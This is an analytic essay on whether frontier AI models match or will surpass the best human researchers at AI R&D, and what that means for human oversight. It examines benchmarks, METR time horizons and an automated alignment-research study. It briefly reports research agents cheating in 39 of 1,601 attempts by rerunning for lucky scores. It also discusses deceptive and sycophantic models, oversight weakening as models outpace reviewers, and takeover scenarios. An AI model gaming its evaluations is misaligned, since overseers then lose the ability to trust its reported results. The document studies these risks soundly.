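# Whether AI systems will catch up with the smartest humans, and what that would mean for oversight of AI research

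## What it means for an AI to match the smartest researchers

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones by training very large neural networks first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Most people use these models as chatbots. The same model can also work as an agent, using software that lets it run programs, read the results and choose its next step, repeating this for minutes or days with little human help.

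AI R&D is the research and engineering of building and improving AI models. It includes choosing what to investigate, writing code, running experiments on scarce and expensive chips, and interpreting the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model within the company, which often begins before anyone outside has seen the model. External deployment is release to customers or the public.

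Research ability gets special attention because AI that has it could speed up science and technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human research labor would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. His *An Alien Mind* (2026) divides it into goal alignment, whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal people set it, and value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when its goals are unclear or in conflict, or when a situation is unlike any in its training. Oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what AI systems do. Either is possible without the other, since a well-aligned model might do good work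 that nobody can check, and a competent reviewer might catch a badly aligned model attempting something harmful.

### The argument in five premises

One argument about where AI R&D is heading goes like this:

1. The best AI models and the best human researchers are now comparably capable at AI R&D.
2. Models will move ahead of the best researchers.
3. People will then be less able to judge AI research, including research on whether the models themselves are safe.
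4. Unknown risk, meaning the expected harm from faults that developers have not identified, will grow in absolute terms, even if each model is better aligned than the one before.
5. Developers may therefore have to hold a model back for a time in order to study it.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. Models might fall short of the best researchers today but surpass them in a few years, which would make premise 1 false but change little else. They might match the best researchers and then stop improving, perhaps because nobody finds a good way to train research judgment. They might become much better than people at research while people remain able to oversee them, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it and other AI systems can help with the checking (methods called scalable oversight). People might also lose the ability to follow AI research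 but face less danger, if faults become rare or mild enough to make up for that loss.

The last premise is a judgment about trade-offs, and someone who accepts the other four can reject it. Delay also carries risk. Pachocki, who wants slowdowns, says the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI that others build.

A petition from July 2026 has a similar structure. In it, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D, meaning to deliberately limit its speed so that safety work can keep up. IFP, a think tank in Washington, broke the petition into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. The first claim is easy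 to confuse with premise 1, but it concerns how much of the work machines do, not whether they match the best researchers. A company could hand nearly all of its research to a large number of mediocre agents, even if none of them matched its best scientist. It could also have a brilliant model and use it for very little of the research.

### Equal to whom, and at what

Parity means that the best models and the best human researchers do a stated kind of work about equally well. Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying the kind of work, and some of the rest is in deciding which models and researchers are the best.

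Popular definitions of human-level AI tend to leave open which tasks count and which humans AI must match. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," without specifying which humans. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra complained in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that people read phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" so differently that two people can agree on a definition and disagree about whether AI already meets it. Cotra's preferred milestone, which doesn't compare AI with people, is a population of AI systems that, with its chips, power plants and robots, could keep itself going and growing if every human died.

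Whether an AI has matched human researchers depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. An average machine learning professional, an expert in one area of the field and the best person alive at it are far apart in ability, and a model might pass them years apart or within a few months. "The best person alive" may not even be one person. Whoever designs the cleverest experiments is probably not also the world's best debugger, so a model that equals each of them at their own specialty has matched a composite of several people. The comparison also depends on the tools the human has. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a "human baseline" at a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids then available in developed countries. Robin Hanson quotes the passage in a review on the blog Overcoming Bias. Leading AI researchers now work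 with frontier models, and it is easier for a model to match a researcher who works unaided than the same researcher working with the model's help.

The people who check AI research are seldom the smartest researchers, so if oversight depends on them, it can start to weaken before any model matches the top researchers.

Research work also comes in different sizes. A task might be to fix a fault in a training program, while a project might be to find out why a training method fails and devise a better one. A job is a succession of projects, some of which the researcher has to think of, and it involves working with colleagues, changing plans and remembering what went wrong last year. Success at one size does not carry over to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed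 at least one human intervention. High-level research planning made up a minimal share of what researchers handed over. In January, Cotra had observed that the agents of that time beat human experts on one-shot tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects, partly because they were poor at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides AI research into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection means coming up with ideas, deciding which to try first and interpreting the results. Skill at selection is most of what researchers call research taste, the ability to choose problems and experiments worth pursuing and judge results that no test can score. A model that matched the smartest researchers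 at implementation could still leave a project's pace surprisingly modest. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a roughly hundredfold speedup in coding would make AI progress about five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to argue about what the results meant.

Matching a single researcher is also a different standard from matching a team. People in a good research group know different things and notice each other's mistakes. A company can run a thousand copies of a model, but copies with the same blind spot tend to miss the same mistakes, so they are more like one tireless person than a team. At the far end of this range, Bostrom put a "civilization baseline," parity with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

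Speed and cost also matter. Suppose a model writes research reports as good as a leading scientist's, thirty times as fast. It has reached parity in quality, but reviewers now receive thirty reports in the time they used to receive one. Comparing single reports would miss this change. If a model needs a large part of a company's computing budget to equal the best researcher, its parity makes little practical difference yet.

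Reliability can open an even wider gap than speed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need little original thought. It forecast that at the end of 2026, models would succeed half the time on such tasks when they would take a person years or even decades, but the same models would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks that would take a person more like hours or days.

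### Why the skills are uneven

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who is very good at mathematics usually reads well and can plan a trip. AI models have what researchers call a jagged profile. They are far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others that look no harder to a person.

AI systems' abilities are uneven partly because of how companies train them. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A training program can score code by running it against tests millions of times. It cannot as easily score whether an experiment was worth doing, which Kokotajlo and Lifland give as a main reason to expect the implementation of experiments to be automated before their selection. Companies' priorities also affect which abilities improve. Pachocki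 says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics specifically but has given priority to automated AI research and alignment research.

Machine and human intelligence come from different processes, so machine intelligence is, in Pachocki's words, "not directly comparable to human intelligence." An AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. Pachocki adds that as models surpass people in more areas, it gets harder to understand exactly how capable they are. Parity may therefore not arrive as a clear event that everyone recognizes, which weakens premise 1 as a statement about general intelligence, though the premise can still be definite for particular kinds of research work.

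The comparison is also biased because people treat their own mix of abilities as normal. Gregory Lewis, who wrote on the measurement of AI as a contractor for the research group Forethought, imagines a bat scientist who describes humans as having "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar." To the bat, human abilities are the jagged ones. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) attributes this pattern to how each group varies. He argues that human brains are similar enough for a single axis of ability to fit them fairly well. Language models also resemble one another and have their own axis, which correlates only weakly with the human one.

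### No scale of capability has equal units

Lewis's main argument is about numbers, and it is relevant to any claim that models are catching up, are slightly behind, or will soon be twice as good.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful, so 2 kelvin is twice as hot as 1 kelvin, though the same isn't true of degrees Celsius. Claiming that AI progress is accelerating requires at least an interval scale of capability, which Lewis argues nobody has.

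Test scores usually put people in the right order of ability, but they don't show how much better one person is than another. If one person gets six questions out of ten right on a mathematics exam and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50 percent better. The score may not be proportional to whatever the test measures, and that may not be proportional to what people actually care about.

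More sophisticated methods eventually run into the same problem. The Elo system, used in chess, turns wins and losses into ratings, and a given difference in rating corresponds to a given chance of winning. That makes it a real scale of the ability to beat opponents, but most work has no opponent. A model that outscores another on coding problems 999 times in 1,000 may be only a little better at coding, but very consistently so. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10 percent more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1 percent will hire Alice nearly every time, while an employer who can detect only differences of 50 percent will often hire Bob, even though the applicants' abilities are the same in both cases.

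The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its central equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. With α_b equal to 1, a model that scores 88 percent is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27 percent is one unit below it, so the index puts them three units apart. These distances depend on the shape of the curve, which Epoch chose by convention. A version with straight lines in place of the S fits the data practically as well, so the distances between models rest on an assumption, though their ranking is fairly solid.

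A model's time horizon, which looks like a more concrete measure, is the length of task it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, determines task length by timing people on software tasks. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability in equal units, the step between those two versions would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Lewis suspects the jump is so large because people need exponentially more time as problems get harder for them, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in minutes. Even the error rate in predicting text, which has a clean scientific scale, has no known linear relation to what a model can do.

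This weakens the argument less than one might fear. To claim that a model has reached or passed parity is to say that it does about as well as the best people at a stated kind of work, or better, and tests can supply that kind of ranking. But a statement such as "models are now 90 percent as good as the best researchers" has no clear meaning, and neither does a date for overtaking them extrapolated from such a percentage. Lewis recommends arguing about specific matters in their own terms, and economic measures come out as the least bad of those surveyed in the essay.

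Even ranking a model against a person is hard when each is better at different skills. If the model is better at coding and the person is better at choosing experiments, which of them is the better researcher depends on how much each skill matters for the work.

### A project with five steps

Suppose a research project has five steps: choosing the problem, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the result. Suppose also that the project succeeds only if every step does, and that the steps are independent. The project's probability of success is then the product of the steps' probabilities.

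Suppose a research project has five steps, and a person succeeds at each with probability 0.9. The person's chance of completing all five is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Suppose a model succeeds at four of the steps with probability 0.99 each, but at choosing the problem with probability only 0.5. Its chance of completing all five is 0.99⁴ × 0.5, or 0.48.

So the model is better at four of the five steps but worse at the project as a whole. A test that averaged the scores for each step would give the person 0.90 and the model 0.89, which looks like parity. The average hides how much the weak step hurts the model, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Improving that one skill would be enough for the model to overtake the person. If its skill at choosing problems rose from 0.5 to about 0.61, it would draw level on the whole project, and at 0.9 it would be far ahead, succeeding 86 percent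 of the time. A person who chooses the problem and leaves the other four steps to the model gets the same 86 percent today, which is better than either manages alone.

On longer projects, whether the person or the model is more likely to succeed depends on how often the model's weak skill is needed. With twenty steps, of which the model is weak at only one, the person's chance of success falls to 0.12 and the model's only to 0.41. If the twenty steps are four rounds of the original five, so that someone has to choose a good problem four times, the model's chance is 0.05 and the person is still more likely to succeed. Lewis uses the same arithmetic to explain why long software tasks separate models more sharply than short ones. If a task is a chain of n small actions, the chance of finishing it is roughly the chance of completing one action raised to the power n. Over fifty actions, success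 rates of 0.99 and 0.98 per action become 0.61 and 0.36 for the whole task.

If a model fails a task 52% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.52¹⁰, which is above 0.99. For some work, this gives the model a decisive advantage. For example, when a program must pass a fixed set of tests, running the tests identifies a successful attempt with little effort.

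Research often comes without such tests. The ten attempts produce ten reports, of which about five are sound and about five are neat pieces of work on a badly chosen problem. Someone who cannot tell them apart and picks one at random is back to a 48 percent chance of getting a sound one. If a reviewer approves 90 percent of the sound reports and 30 percent of the unsound ones, an approved report is sound about 73 percent of the time. If the unsound reports become more convincing and the reviewer approves them as often as the sound ones, that figure drops back to 48 percent, no matter how many attempts the model makes. How much extra attempts help depends on the judgment of whoever sorts them, so the claim about oversight in premise 3 matters even to people who care only about getting good research done.

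The attempts may not be independent either, because copies of one model have the same training and may well have the same taste in problems. If all ten choose the same problem, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of at least one success is about 0.5.

### The crossover, and two things it is not

The crossover is the point after which the best models do a particular kind of work better than the best humans. Like parity, it is specific to one kind of work, so AI R&D can have many crossovers, years apart. Even a small advantage can be enough for the models to do better every time. Lewis notes that the best chess engines would never lose to a human player, however many games they played, in large part because they don't make the clear mistakes that cause people to lose.

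Bostrom used the same word for something else. In *Superintelligence*, the crossover is the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer by the work of others upon it. Reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, summarize the model behind this in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

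Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's crossover is the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of that effort. After it, more capable AI systems contribute more to developing even more capable ones, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

The notes use Google search to illustrate how little an ordinary product speeds up its own improvement. If Google made search 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spent about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its working time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. A 10 percent improvement in Google's services would make its staff close to 10 percent more productive only if they relied on those services for everything they did, including eating and organizing their thoughts.

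Either crossover can happen without the other. A company might have a model that is better than its best scientists but, out of caution, let people do most of the research. It might also run so many fast, cheap agents that they drive most of its progress, even though its best scientists are still better than any of them. In the September 2026 statement that Fortune reported, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. People could have that authority whether or not the systems were better researchers.

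Hanson's review disputes a further claim in Bostrom's book, that a single project could improve itself so much faster than everyone else that it could take over the world within weeks. Hanson argues that intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, each of which takes work to improve, so no one project is likely to improve faster than the rest of the world combined. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion within one project, but it does little to weaken premises 1 and 2, because several companies could pass the best human researchers at about the same time, skill by skill, without such an explosion.

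Superintelligence is further off than either crossover. The word usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. An AI that is hopeless at running a small shop but slightly better than the best researcher at designing training methods would satisfy premise 2 for that research. The people responsible for it could already have trouble judging its work.

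### Sharper definitions from the AI Futures Project

Forecasters need definitions that someone could later check, and the AI Futures Project has written the most detailed ones for AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 version starts with the superhuman coder, an AI agent that handles the coding in AI research but not the choice of experiments. Using 5 percent of its computing budget, a company could run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's top coder. The superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for all of AI research, compared with the best human researcher. Both milestones go well beyond matching the best humans, because they also require a large advantage in speed and number.

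The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) loosened the conditions and separated coding from research taste. The table lists its milestones.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces a company's whole coding staff: used alone, as productive as the human coders would be without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automates AI R&D fully, with research taste as good as if every researcher at the company were as skilled as the top one | 1% for research taste, plus the automated coder's 5% |
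| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher | Same as for the superhuman AI researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI computing power |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | None given beyond a large technology company's resources |

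The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives a rule of thumb for the automated coder: the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

"Twice the gap" sounds like the sort of claim that Lewis says nobody can make, and the forecasters go to some trouble to give it a meaning. They imagine drawing endless researchers from whatever process produced the company's real ones, find the percentile at which the AI would fall, and convert that percentile into standard deviations, s, on a bell curve. The condition is then

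s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent AI researcher is nine above it. This gives the term a definite meaning, but by stipulation, much as an IQ scale does. No human is nine standard deviations above the median, so nobody could check the figure by comparing the AI with a person.

The superhuman AI researcher, as defined in December 2025, is the milestone closest to premise 1. Despite its name, it only needs to match the best human in research taste, but this is still a much stronger condition than parity on a set of research tasks. The system must do all of AI R&D, including choosing problems, well enough that the company no longer needs human researchers, and it must do so on a small share of the company's computers. The model in the five-step example would fail that standard, even though it beats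 the person at four of the five steps.

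## How today's best models compare with top researchers

On November 20, 2026, METR updated its measurements of how well public AI models do the work that AI R&D requires. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models are improving quickly and their abilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing numbers from The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still do worse than people on work that requires judgment.

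### What a time horizon measures

The "work week" in that result is a time horizon, the measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To time its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes people time t:

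P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success is one half, and β is how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

Horizons shrink quickly at higher reliability. If h were 40 hours and β were 1, the model would succeed on 80 percent of 10-hour tasks, 90 percent of tasks of about 4.4 hours, and 99 percent of tasks of about 24 minutes. METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 percent but not at 99 percent, because measuring the 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

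A model with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

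The people in METR's comparison are good, but not the world's best researchers. Most attended one of the world's top hundred universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. Those who did the machine learning and cybersecurity tasks had less experience than those who did the software tasks. They also started each task knowing nothing about the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would need less time. So a model with a one-week horizon can complete tasks that would take a capable newcomer a week about half the time.

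A time horizon also doesn't show whether the model beats the person. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its calculation, so a 40-hour task is one that took about 40 hours for the people who completed it, and others may have given up. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for these failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong.

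### Why the models are getting harder to measure

By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, and it added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours.

The estimates had been getting less precise for some time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes, about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Measuring the rest is expensive. Timing three people on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours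 of skilled work, and a stronger model might be out by the time they finished.

The November update adds tasks far longer than the original ones, but their lengths are again estimates. ErnestScribbler finds that if the human times were consistently too high or too low by the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time, however, changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

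Even accurate times would measure difficulty unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports Lewis's argument that minutes are not equal units of capability.

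Another difficulty is that METR chose its original tasks so that a computer could score them. The November update has more open-ended tasks, whose results somebody has to judge. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Test tasks and everyday work

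METR calls its original tasks much "cleaner" than real work. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, the agents did substantially worse.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are far longer than those in internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how models do at employees' real tasks. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. For the best models of September 1, Naam extrapolates an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. By OpenAI's estimate, a model would succeed four times in five only on employees'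 tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

The ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam inferred the longer horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than from METR measurements. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of their requests were impossible, even a perfect worker would never reach 80 percent success and so would have no 80 percent horizon. Naam replies to this objection and to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, so there is some gap.

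Epoch AI ran a similar comparison on a smaller scale, giving six models real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the two models in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index. Epoch's employees are capable researchers, but this is an ordinary professional standard, well below the level of the best scientist at a leading AI company.

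Researchers are also harder for AI to match when they have the newest models. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment used only one task, so this number may not carry over to other research.

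### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Another kind of evidence is how much of their work researchers hand over to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of AI R&D, oversight of AI agents, and computing power use. By the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

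Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in the work, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. By "led," Anthropic appears to mean AL4. At that level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work at AL5, but it was at least a collaborator, a lower level on the scale, in over 90 percent of the work.

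To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate Claude models judged how automated that work was.

The models that rated the importance of Anthropic's models were also made by Anthropic. They were separate from the Claude that did the investigating, but they may share its blind spots and overrate work that resembles their own. Staff who did the tasks could rate a random sample of them, which would show how far to trust the result.

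The steep rise since February also depends on where the threshold for "leads" lies. Suppose people made a third of the important decisions in some kind of task in February and a tenth by August. If the threshold were between the two, that kind of task would go from not counting at all to counting in full. So a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent could reflect a much smaller change in what Claude can do.

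The 26 percent is good evidence that Claude is useful to researchers, but weak evidence that it is as good as the best of them. Even a perfectly accurate rating would show only who does the work, not who would do it best. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at about twice the historical rate.

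### AI and human researchers on the same problem

In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI and people work on the same research problem. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. One was deception, which the study defines as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. Another was sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

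Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, looked at the score and tried again. They could see each other's results. Chen and colleagues didn't let them copy the behavior of a stronger model into the weaker one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. For each benchmark b, it is

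closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

The baseline is the model's score before the training and the optimum is a perfect score of 1, so a model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combine the results with a geometric mean so that a method has to work on all of them. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third gets 43 percent, where an ordinary average would give 63. If the method doesn't improve one of the benchmarks at all, it gets zero.

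On deception, Claude's best methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs. In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares this with 20 percent for human researchers.

The 28 people in the human group had worked on technical AI safety for at least one year and for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Chen and colleagues gave them up to eight hours to come up with a method and paid them $150 an hour. They could use AI to search for papers and to write up their proposal, but the idea had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. Six of the researchers worked on deception.

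However, the 85 percent figure is for Claude's best methods, while the 20 percent figure is the average of the six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. That means the best person closed between 62 and 71 percent of the gap, depending on whether Anthropic means 20 percent or 20 percentage points. Claude still did better, but by much less than the difference between 85 and 20.

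The people also never learned how their ideas performed after Chen and colleagues carried them out. The agents tested more than 150 methods for deception and kept the best. This is a large advantage when failing to improve on a single benchmark reduces a method's score to zero. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would put the highest score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

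Chen and colleagues took some care to check that the improvements were real. For each fault, they held back a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on all ten the top method beat the untrained model. The methods also worked on larger models than those the agents had practiced on. Anthropic's summary gives the size difference as up to 4.7 times, the largest across the ten faults, while a figure in the full study gives 4.5, the difference for deception. Using an AI monitor, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated runs of the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts was among the methods they report.

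The fixes may have weakened the models' other abilities. In the study's appendix, the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including deception. Those drops were within the margin of error of a fairly small test, so Chen and colleagues say the test rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't establish that ability stayed the same. Anthropic's summary omits that caveat and states that the fixes did not degrade the models' other abilities.

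The study also compares a model's work with that of a whole company. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was working only to improve the audit result, while Anthropic's staff had other goals as well. Even so, it is impressive that a model came so close so quickly, with about 2,400 training examples.

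### Mathematical problems that people had not solved

None of the human groups discussed so far consisted of the best people in the world. In mathematics, models can be compared with the best people, because some problems are famous for being ones that the best mathematicians failed to solve for decades.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of uninterrupted work.

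How much people contributed is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an approach that people already thought promising. That would still be a great achievement, but a different one from finding the approach.

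On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The question concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent is not bounded by any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

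A third case clearly involved human guidance. On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain objects in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital (2026) in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

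These results are the best evidence for premise 1, and some go beyond it, because the models solved problems that the best humans had failed to solve. But mathematicians had posed all three problems long before, and had made them famous by explaining why they mattered. Proofs are also easy to check, so the models could benefit from a huge number of attempts. And nobody publishes a list of the famous problems that thousands of agents worked on for a week without finding anything, so we can't tell from these successes how often such efforts succeed.

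### Research taste

METR's November update also tests research taste. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task from its own line of work, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar." These two statements don't quite agree. A probable explanation is that the best designs are now close to what a METR researcher would find worth using, and opinions differ on whether they are good enough.

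In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. AI research requires similar judgment, because a research lead reading a proposal has to notice, without an answer key, when a step doesn't follow or when a sound argument proves something uninteresting.

Some evidence suggests that human research taste is not far better than that of AI. Chen and colleagues ran their automated researchers 30 times with a human expert's idea as a starting point and 30 times without one. The human ideas made no difference to the results, but if human taste were far better, a good human idea should have helped. An AI judge also rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human ideas. The novelty scores out of 100 were 39 for the agents' methods and 36 for the human ideas on sycophancy, and 42 and 41 on power seeking.

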